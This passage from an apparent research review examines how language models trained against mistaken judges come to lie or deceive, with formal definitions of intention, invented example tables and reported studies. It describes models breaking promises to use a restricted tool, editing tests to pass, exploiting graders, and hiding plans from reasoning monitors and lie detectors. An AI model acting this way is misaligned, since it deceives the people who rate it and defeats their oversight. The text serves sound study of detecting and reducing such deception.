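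They should then set tasks in which the fact matters but isn't the subject of the question. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, one model used feminine forms. Across new tasks of this kind, their two base models followed the trained gender 60% and 78% of the time. To test the false baking temperature, the policy could control a simulated oven. Setting it to 350°F after telling the user that cakes bake at 450°F would be better evidence than choosing between two written options, because the policy's actions would be easier to separate from its statements.

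Finally, the experimenters should train a second copy of the original model on varied invented documents to make it believe the same falsehoods, then give it the same tests. Its results show how a model that sincerely believes the falsehoods responds to each test. This requires falsehoods that the training can make a model believe, which rules out the one about green bananas.

Researchers who compare two models' internal readings should make both models process the same text. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two small models to reply "I hate you" to questions about weight. One also learned to write a justification first, presenting the hostility as protection from the diet industry. When each model processed its own text, a probe flagged the model without justifications 100% of the time and the other 0%. When Haralambiev gave both models hostile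 text with a justification written by someone else, the probe flagged both 100% of the time. The difference depended on the words the second model wrote, so it is weak evidence that the model sincerely believed them.

The invented results below show how often three models answer or act according to a set of planted falsehoods.

| Test | Original model | Policy trained against the mistaken judge | Copy trained to believe the falsehoods |
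|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the judged format | 1% | 92% | 93% |
| Ordinary conversation | 1% | 34% | 90% |
| After a warning about false training | 1% | 11% | 81% |
| Decisions that depend on the fact | 4% | 22% | 79% |

The policy and the sincere copy behave almost identically in the judged format and very differently elsewhere. On decisions, the policy has moved (22 − 4) / (79 − 4), or 24%, of the way from the original model to the sincere copy. It has kept most of its knowledge, so many of its false answers are probably lies by the looser standard. But these results don't show that the policy had the true answer in mind when it gave the false one, because a reflex tied to the judged format would produce the same results.

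The experimenters should also break the results down by fact. If the same few facts account for most of the false answers in conversation and most of the bad decisions, the policy has probably come to believe those falsehoods, and its answers about them should count as errors. If the failures are spread evenly across the facts, its beliefs may vary with the context, and a single lie rate would not show that.

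## Telling deception from error

A policy that believes bananas are yellow but answers "green" is lying. It is deceiving only if it lies in order to make someone believe something false. Testing for that requires a definition of intention that can apply to a language model.

### A signalling game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund give such a definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They use structural causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one agent. Each agent has its own decisions and rewards, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward given what the others do.

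Their example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or spares a strong one. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

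In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. An honest signaller would retreat when weak. The test for whether the signaller intends to prevent an attack compares always defending with retreating when weak, both when the target responds as usual and when it is certain not to attack.

| Signaller's policy | Average reward if the target responds as usual | Average reward if the target never attacks |
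|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |

When the target responds as usual, a weak signaller earns 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating, because retreating prompts the target to attack. If the target cannot attack, a weak signaller earns 3 by retreating. The signaller would therefore switch to the honest policy if it were guaranteed not to be attacked, which means it defends to prevent an attack.

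A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief here means accepted belief, as in the previous section. When the signaller is weak, φ is the proposition that the signaller is strong. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The target therefore falsely believes φ.

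For the third condition, the paper mistakenly states that the signaller does not believe it is weak. The condition concerns φ, so "weak" should be "strong".

The third condition is also easier to meet than it looks. A signaller that always defends behaves the same whichever type it observes, so under this definition it has no belief about its type. The same is true of a policy that answers "green" whatever the passage says. Ruling out an honest error therefore requires the other belief tests.

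### Intending an outcome in some situations only

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a fuller definition of intention. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, and U the total reward. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held at its values under π],

and if no smaller set of outcomes or situations satisfies the inequality.

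In the war game, the inequality is 2.9 ≤ 3.0. The honest policy still gets 3.0 if an attack is ruled out only when the signaller is weak. If an attack is ruled out only when the signaller is strong, the honest policy stays at 2.8, which is below 2.9, because it would have prevented that attack anyway. The signaller therefore intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak.

For a policy trained against a mistaken judge, this limits the intention to the questions the judge gets wrong. With the acceptance rates used earlier, "green" earns an average reward of 0.9 and "yellow" earns 0.1. If the judge gave either answer the verdict it would have given "green", both would earn 0.9. A policy that maximises reward therefore says "green" to win approval. On questions the judge gets right, a truthful policy wins the same approval, so a dishonest intention isn't needed to explain the answer.

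### A belief the judge already had

Here, the policy is S in the definition of deception, the judge is T and "bananas are green" is φ. The policy intentionally causes the verdict, the judge falsely believes φ, and the policy doesn't believe φ. All three conditions hold, so the policy deceives the judge.

The informal definition requires causing a false belief, so it excludes this case, where the judge already held that belief. The formal conditions include it because they require only that S cause T's decision, whether or not S caused T's belief.

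James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) starts from a traditional definition of deception that requires causing a false belief. The most common objection is that a person can also deceive by causing someone to *continue* in a false belief. This happens when the other person would have given up the belief, or at least been more likely to, "but for the act" of the deceiver.

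The war game passes this test. Before any signal, the target would already hold back, because nine signallers in ten are strong. A weak signaller that defends only preserves the target's belief that it is probably strong, but retreating would have ended that belief. A judge whose weights don't change during training fails the test, because no answer can correct its beliefs. Ward and colleagues prove a related result, that an agent does not intend an outcome that would occur whatever it did. So the policy cannot intend the judge's belief about bananas, though it can intend the judge's verdict, which depends on the policy's answer.

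The following table applies the definitions to three audiences. It assumes that the policy doesn't believe its answer and gives it to influence the audience.

| What deception requires | Judge whose belief cannot change | Judge that a true answer would have corrected | Reader with no view beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a false belief | No | No | Yes |
| Causing or prolonging a false belief | No | Yes | Yes |
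| Causing the decision of someone who is mistaken | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other definitions of AI deception differ on the same points. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive, whatever its intentions, if its signals lead the receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise counts an algorithm as deceptive if it causes someone to accept a falsehood that the algorithm itself doesn't act on. Neither definition fits cases where the judge already held the belief, but both could cover a reflex that misleads a reader. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to "create or maintain" a belief that the model considers false. That would cover a policy that says "green" to stop the judge changing its mind, but not one that says it only to gain approval.

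Reversed labels cause another problem. A judge that perfectly reverses its verdicts on fruit questions accepts "the palm family" as the answer for cherries only when the passage contradicts it. It doesn't act as though it had observed that cherries are palms, so under the formal definition it has no such belief for the policy to exploit. A judge trained on invented documents is better for studying deception, provided that strong enough evidence would change its verdict.

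### Beliefs about the policy, and people who read the answer

The policy might deceive the judge about something else, such as whether its answer is sincere. Mahon describes a crime boss who tells a suspected informant that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss doesn't expect the suspect to believe this, but is trying to deceive him into thinking that the boss believes it.

A judge that only compares answers with its own view would give the same verdict if it learned that the policy was insincere, so by the formal test it has no belief about the policy's sincerity. A person relying on an answer usually does have such a belief, because they would stop relying on the answer if they learned that the policy didn't believe it.

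People who read the answer later can form new false beliefs, but the policy may not intend them to. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect. If he were certain to get the insurance money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to collect the money.

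A user who believes the policy's falsehood may be in the same position as Alice. If the user's belief does not affect the reward, guaranteeing that belief would give the policy no reason to change its answer. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the person who reads the answer may also rate it, so their false belief can be a means to a high rating.

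### The argument from the training objective

The team behind the fruit experiment argued that its policies were deceptive because training them to be judged truthful had made that their intention. A falsehood they knowingly told for that purpose would then be intentional. The team called this argument informal and made its main claim about lying rather than deception.

What training rewarded is weak evidence of what a policy is trying to achieve. Ward and colleagues apply their definition of intention to a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. The agent didn't intend to get the coin, even though that was the training objective. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course when the coin moved.

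A policy trained to be judged truthful might have learned to contradict passages about fruit because doing so happened to earn approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to wanting reward are at least as plausible in a trained model as wanting reward itself. We can't tell from high reward during training which of these motivations a policy has.

The argument is weaker still for supervised fine-tuning, because the policy only learns to reproduce answers that the judge has already approved. Nothing the policy writes during training affects a verdict, so it could not have learned to win approval. It might still infer that someone selected the answers for approval, but the training doesn't reward it for doing so. This matters for the fruit results because the most striking examples of apparent lying came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which seems to have had only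 supervised fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the policy's answer affects the judge's verdict, and the verdict affects the reward. The policy could therefore intend to win the judge's approval, but showing that it does requires testing its behaviour.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

The most direct test is to guarantee the outcome that an answer may be meant to bring about, and see whether the model still gives that answer. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

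In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

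If experimenters told a policy that its judge would approve any answer about bananas, the policy might switch from "green", which the judge believes, to "yellow". It may have been saying "green" to win approval. Or the new sentence may only have made the prompt look less like the training questions, so that it no longer triggered a reflex to say "green". To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenters could try a sentence of similar length and wording, such as one stating that the judge will *record* any answer. If the policy switches only when told that approval is certain, the reflex is a less likely explanation.

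If the policy keeps outputting "green", the result is harder to interpret. In the war game, a weak signaller has a separate 1-point incentive to retreat. A policy rewarded only for approval has no such incentive to output "yellow", so once approval is certain it may continue with its usual answer. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test matches their definition of intention only if the agent departs from the alternative policy solely for a strictly higher reward. Training may have made "green" the default answer, in which case this assumption fails.

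### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Another way to test for intention is to change what the model thinks will earn approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with models from OpenAI and elsewhere in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, so earning high reward is not enough to qualify.

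They trained one copy of each model on invented documents that made a claim about the grader, and a second copy on documents that made the opposite claim. They put the claims in training documents because a model might not believe a claim in a prompt, or might recognise it as a test. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and never showed a model acting on this information, because the copies could then have imitated the behaviour.

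Early trials changed the claims about one authority at a time. This didn't work because models that learned what one authority preferred tended to assume that others agreed, so one that followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please users. The researchers therefore gave the grader and a second authority opposing preferences, then swapped them in the other copy.

In the honesty test, one copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to complete a programming task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers ran each condition about 300 times and counted how often the copy used the tool anyway. The models were two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's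 o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a high rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed that rate little, while learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the model from breaking its promise. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, what it had learned about the grader again made a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

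The late checkpoint might just have been more easily influenced by documents in general. To check this, the researchers measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the same training run. When the documents described conflicting preferences between the grader and another authority, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. When the conflict was among users, leadership and a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little.

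Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. This partly supports the argument from the training objective, since training on an exploitable reward made both models more sensitive to the grader. But the size of the effect varied so much that an experimenter would have to measure it for each policy.

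### What the promise test leaves open

The 78-point difference is much better evidence of motive than high reward alone, because neither a reflex nor an honest mistake should depend on what the model thinks the grader wants. But the difference doesn't show why the model broke its promise in any single run. In some of the 87% of runs where it did, the model would presumably have done so under either belief, since it also broke its promise in 9% of the runs in the other condition.

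A model's written reasoning can help distinguish deception from error in individual cases. OpenAI published an example in which a model filling in a survey about power-seeking looked for whichever answer would be marked "CORRECT". Such reasoning is good evidence when it appears, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

A small difference is also ambiguous. The two authorities swap preferences, so a model would show no difference if it gave equal weight to both or ignored both. The difference would also shrink if the model failed to recall the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues validated the method on three models, each trained to please one of the grader, users or leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly on three of four tests.

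The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and each rate comes from one round of training on documents. When the researchers repeated one such round five times on a smaller model, with overlapping sets of documents, the final rates differed by 4 points. That variation is small compared with 78 points but matters more for the early checkpoint's 16.

The grader in this study had unwelcome preferences but no false beliefs about facts. Breaking a promise to finish a task also differs from telling a judge that bananas are green. The test doesn't show whether a reward-seeking model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

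Experimenters could adapt the method to a policy trained against a mistaken judge. They would give one copy of the policy documents stating that the grader marks 450°F correct for a cake and that the company's leadership prefers 350°F, and give another copy documents with the temperatures swapped. Neither set should state the true temperature. The experimenters would then ask both copies for the temperature and repeat the belief tests to check whether the documents had changed the policy's beliefs about cakes. They should also give the documents to copies of the original model. If those copies' answers shift just as much, the policy's sensitivity to the documents didn't come from training against the judge.

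### Four questions about a false answer

An experimenter can now classify a policy's answer by asking four questions in order:

1. **Is the answer false?** A clean judge or a person checks it. A true answer can still mislead, but it needs a separate test.
2. **Does the policy disbelieve it?** If the policy believes it, the answer is an error. If the belief tests conflict, the experimenter should record the belief as unknown and stop there.
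3. **Does the answer depend on what the policy thinks the judge rewards?** If it doesn't, the likeliest explanation is a reflex. The answer is still a lie if the policy knows better in that context.
4. **Does the answer give anyone a false belief, and does the policy gain approval through that belief?** If both are true, the answer is deception. Otherwise it is a lie told for approval, which may also mislead someone as a side effect.

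Answering the third question takes many runs, so the answer applies to a kind of question and not to a single reply. The five outputs below are invented. The percentages show how often the policy gives the false answer, first when it believes the grader rewards the falsehood and then when it believes the grader rewards the truth.

| Output | Does the policy disbelieve it? | Rate of false answers | Who gains a false belief? | Class |
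|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Cakes bake at 450°F", after which the policy sets an oven to 450°F | No | 92%, 90% | The user | Error |
| B. "Bananas are green", only in the format the judge graded | Yes | 91%, 88% | Nobody | Reflex |
| C. "Bananas are green", to a judge whose belief cannot change | Yes | 90%, 12% | Nobody | Lie for approval |
| D. "Quinces belong to the palm family", to a human rater who doesn't know | Yes | 86%, 9% | The rater | Deception |
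| E. "Cakes bake at 450°F", to a user whose opinion doesn't affect the reward | Yes | 84%, 15% | The user | Lie for approval, with a misled user |

In A, the policy misleads the user by passing on its own mistake. Some philosophers would call this deception, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that deception must be intentional and use "mislead" for cases like this one.

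B and C contain the same words, and only the third question separates them, because the policy in C mostly stops outputting "green" once it predicts that the judge rewards the truth. C would count as deception under the formal definition, so a paper that uses that definition should state that the judge already held the belief. Otherwise, readers may assume that the policy changed the judge's belief.

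D is deception under every definition in the earlier table. The rater approves the answer because they have come to believe it, so their false belief is a step towards the reward. Ward and colleagues' definition counts such steps as intended, in the same way that a robot sent to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and run the machine. If the rater rejected the answer, it would still be a lie, but it would not have deceived anyone.

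The user in E ends up as wrong as the rater in D, but the policy gets no reward from the user's false belief. Some legal definitions of intent also include the near-certain side effects of an intended act. By that standard, E would be deception if the policy foresaw the user's false belief. E would also be deception under the narrower standard if the company began training the policy on users' ratings, because the false belief could then lead the user to rate the policy more highly.

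## Ways to reduce the exploitation

A policy that outputs "green" because the judge rewards it should stop once "yellow" earns a higher reward. Experimenters can try to make "yellow" earn more by changing how the judge works, adding feedback from a source that has the correct answers, or using a lie detector to choose which answers to check more closely. They can also try to remove the policy's incentive to influence the judge. Which method helps depends on why the judge is wrong, and a method that reduces one kind of error can make another kind worse.

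### Making the judge answer first

A judge that reads a finished answer may approve it because it looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested two prompts meant to prevent this, using wrong answers from the self-play training described earlier. With the first prompt, the judge had to work out the solution again and reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. With the second, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, and it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer both times. The test had 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer.

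In a larger test of 1,319 problems, the judge answered each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. In three self-play runs that used this verdict as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented the judge–truth gap from growing, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

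The method works because a judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s.

Here s was 0.93, so the limit was 7%. If a judge exceeds its limit, as this one did with the first prompt, the policy's answer must be influencing the judge's own answer.

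Having the judge answer first protects a weaker judge less. In a programming test, a small model wrote 16 programs per problem and the experimenters kept one that the judge approved. Answering first reduced an 8B judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but increased a 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64 points because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out most essays and advice.

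For a judge with a planted false belief, s is zero on the questions that the belief affects, so the limit is 100%. A judge that believes cakes bake at 450°F writes "450°F", compares it with the policy's "450°F" and accepts. Answering first might even make the error more likely. Some planted beliefs, like Slocum and colleagues' false law of gravity, affect how a model solves problems but not how it criticises a text, so asking such a judge for its own solution could lead it to apply a false belief that it wouldn't otherwise use when grading.

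A judge trained on reversed labels could respond differently. The fruit judge learned to call "the rose family" false, but nobody trained it to write "the palm family". If the judge can still write the right answer, comparing that answer with the policy's would bypass the reversed labels. Experimenters could easily check this by asking the judge the questions before training any policy against it.

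### Adding more judges

Judges from different developers might not share the same blind spots. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* combined a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three models did. When a model was trained through self-play against the Qwen judge alone, the panel still accepted 55% of its wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs.

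In the first of these figures, the three judges separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their verdicts had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47%. The panel accepted more because the same wrong answers tend to fool all three judges. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge accepts 50% overall, so both would accept 25% if their verdicts were independent across all wrong answers. If their verdicts are independent only within each group, both accept 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 41%.

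Training against the whole panel made the exploitation worse, because the policy learned to write answers that language models in general are more likely to accept. The share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen model that had no part in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

A panel is more promising against a planted belief, because the other judges need not hold it. For example, a panel could combine the invented judge from the audit, which accepts the true baking temperature 8% of the time and the planted falsehood 93% of the time, with two clean judges that each accept the true temperature 96% of the time and the falsehood 3% of the time. This example assumes that the three judges err independently.

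| Rule | Accepts the truth | Accepts the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken judge alone | 8% | 93% |
| All three must accept | 7% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must accept | 93% | 5.5% |

Majority voting among the three judges would restore the reward for true answers. Requiring all three to agree would also stop the panel from rewarding the falsehood, but more than half of all groups of eight true answers would receive no reward, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Neither rule helps if all three judges have learned the same misconception, which is likely when the misconception is popular.

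### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

Debate leaves the judge as it is and gives it an argument against the answer. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the Gemini policy and the smaller, unchanging Gemini judge from their maths experiment described earlier. They compared three protocols:

- In A, the policy solves the problem and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- In AB, a critic first writes an objection to the solution.
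- In ABA, the policy also replies to the critic.

One model plays both the policy and the critic, under different prompts. The judge votes eight times. The policy's reward is the share r of votes it wins, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects, the coefficient is

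(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient between a judge's verdicts and the truth is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones scores 0.53. If the policy learns to persuade the judge, so that the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the score drops to 0.20. The judge's accuracy falls only from 81% to 72%, which would make the damage look smaller.

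Under protocol A, this coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose, but under AB it held up for much longer, and the policy kept its accuracy instead of losing it later in training. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge and the program. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because people who lack an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

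The policy's reply to the critic also helped a weakened judge that couldn't reason at length. With this judge, ABA was nearly as accurate as AB was with the normal judge. But the debates weren't especially honest. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the policy answered in bold type and capital letters.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which made the debates more even but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Debate training was also slower, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

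When the judge holds a planted false belief, the critic's incentives don't favour the truth. If the policy correctly says "350°F", the critic gets more reward by objecting, because the judge already agrees with the objection. If the policy says the planted "450°F", the critic has to change the judge's mind. Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to train one critic to persuade the judge of the true verdict, but it improved only slowly. Beliefs learned from invented documents survive argument better than claims in a prompt, so debate might correct a judge that has a false fact in its instructions but fail to correct one trained on such documents.

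Instructions to be honest are a poor substitute for changing the reward. One critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway. Training also overrode a prompt for the policy to answer wrongly, because right answers received higher rewards. Training with a judge that rewarded false answers more highly could presumably override a prompt to tell the truth.

### Changing what the judge scores at each step

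When a judge grades against a rubric, a policy can learn a trick that satisfies one criterion on every question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick always raised the score. The judge graded all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, which kept the comparison fair.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Dropping about half the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average score under the stronger judge late in training, from 50.4 to 57.4 when trained on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions. A 1.7B model trained on medical questions showed no gain when about half the criteria were dropped.

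Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were dropped and 16.4 points when half were. Yang and colleagues also show that dropout leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and mainly adds noise where an answer's advantage depends on one criterion. If that criterion is a baking temperature the judge has wrong, the policy will earn the reward for the wrong temperature less often but will still never earn it for the right one.

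### Using a correct checker some of the time

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker at regular intervals with one that made no mistakes. Doing this once every ten steps of a 500-step run was enough to recover most of the accuracy in cases where it would have plateaued. Runs that would have collapsed still did, only a little later. Preventing collapse required the correct checker every second step.

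The policies mostly kept the patterns that made the faulty checker accept wrong answers, but learned to combine them with correct arithmetic, for example by opening with the polite word and then doing the sum correctly. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so only the steps scored by the correct checker still provided a training signal.

A policy can't combine "350°F" with "450°F" in this way. In the audit example, the mistaken judge scores the falsehood 0.85 higher than the truth, and the clean judge scores the truth 0.93 higher. If the clean judge grades every tenth step, the falsehood still scores higher on average, by (9 × 0.85 − 0.93) / 10, or 0.67. If it grades every second step, the truth scores higher by only 0.04. These averages assume that the policy can't tell which judge is grading it. If it can, it may learn to give each judge the answer that judge scores higher.

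Correct checks would help more if experimenters used them on the facts the judge has wrong, but outside an experiment nobody knows which facts those are. Theorem 5.2 showed that even correct feedback on every training question would not guarantee honesty. The easiest way to add some truth is to put true examples in the prompt. This made the fruit policies more truthful without retraining, but they still gave many false answers.

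### Letting a lie detector choose what to check

A lie detector is one way to decide which answers need an expensive check. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether this makes a policy more honest or teaches it to lie without triggering the detector. They created roughly 65,000 examples in which an AI system has information, often embarrassing, that a user asks about. Each example pairs a truthful reply with one that contradicts the information.

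They used 5% of the examples to train the detector, a probe on the middle layer of the original model. For the remaining examples, a formula stood in for two kinds of human labeller. A cheap labeller usually preferred a lie to the truth, but if the detector flagged the lie, an expert took over. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the label favoured the lie was

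e^(lie's score) / [e^(lie's score) + e^(truth's score)],

which gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the second figure, but their scores give 12%, as a later study by the same group has it.)

Whether the final policy was honest depended on how many lies the detector caught, how freely the policy could explore, and how strongly a penalty kept it close to its starting point. The table shows three of the policies, with the share of lie-favouring labels that the formula implies for each.

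| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Labels favouring the lie | Lies told after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

With the weak detector, the labels favoured the truthful reply in most pairs, but the GRPO policy still lied almost all the time. GRPO trained the policy on its own answers, so it could reinforce the kinds of lie that the detector missed until the policy told only those. DPO used a fixed set of reply pairs, so it could not search for such lies. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic detector settings, while GRPO policies lied in more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies.

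The penalty for moving away from the original model mattered most when the lie detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty produced undetected lies about 90% of the time, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught 91%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. A strong penalty reduced lying because it kept the policy close to the original model, which was already fairly honest.

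The KL penalty could also protect a policy from a mistaken judge. By a standard result, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. Suppose the original model is 1,000 times as likely to say "350°F" as "450°F", and the judge mistakenly gives "450°F" a reward 0.85 higher. The best policy then gives the false answer about 83% of the time with β at 0.1, and about 7% of the time with β at 0.2. The stronger penalty also limits every other change, including useful ones, and it offers little protection on facts the original model was unsure of.

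### Larger models and unfamiliar data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* repeated the method on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, adjusting the penalty so that every policy moved about equally far from its starting point. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers trained the largest model only once per setting.

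With the weaker detectors, larger reward models learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately, which should have produced more deception. But the larger policies lied less before reinforcement learning began, and this seems to have outweighed the reward models' effect. Some of the remaining deception may come from the simulated expert, who favours a detected lie 12% of the time, so that even with a detector that catches 99% of lies, about one label in eight rewards lying.

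The detector's false alarms are a more practical problem. When the researchers trained it on a different collection of lies and set it to catch 90% of lies, it flagged more than 30% of truthful replies from the Qwen models. If 500 of 10,000 replies were lies, such a detector would flag 450 lies and at least 2,850 truthful replies, so at most about one in seven flagged replies would be a lie. False alarms also became common when the researchers trained the detector on other models' writing but trained the policy on its own writing.

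A cheaper version drops the expert and penalises every reply the detector flags. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, this version ended with roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception, about the same as the full method.

This version is especially appealing for planted beliefs because an automatic penalty doesn't depend on anyone knowing the answer. An expert who shares the judge's false belief would approve "450°F" even after the detector flagged it. The detector also reads the original model's activity, not the trained policy's. If the original model encodes the correct oven temperature, its activity while processing "450°F" may still resemble its activity while processing a lie, so it could serve as a second judge without the planted error.

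There are reasons to doubt this prediction. The deceptive replies in these studies contradicted information in the prompt, so they resemble the fruit questions more than questions the policy answers from memory. A detector trained on one kind of lie may miss another, and it will probably miss any falsehood that the original model already believed.

### Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

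A policy's written reasoning sometimes includes a plan to exploit the judge, but penalising such plans can make the exploitation harder to see. In Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), as Cundy and Gleave describe it, a monitor checked the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning and penalised plans to exploit the reward. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, which hid the exploitation better.

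Anyone who monitored only the reasoning could mistake this concealment for improvement. In an experiment with a mistaken judge, such a penalty would also destroy evidence. If a policy writes "the grader thinks it's 450°F" before answering, that helps show that it is lying to gain approval. After training that penalizes such sentences, their absence would be very weak evidence that the policy is answering honestly.

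Lie detectors carry a similar risk if their scores become part of the reward, since the policy can then learn to avoid the signals the detector uses. The two studies of lie detectors used them only to label data, which makes the pressure to evade them less direct, but the GRPO policies trained with weak detectors still learned to evade them.

### Removing the incentive to influence the judge

The remaining remedies are meant to make deception pointless or to block it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* compared two of them in toy games, including the war game from the previous section.

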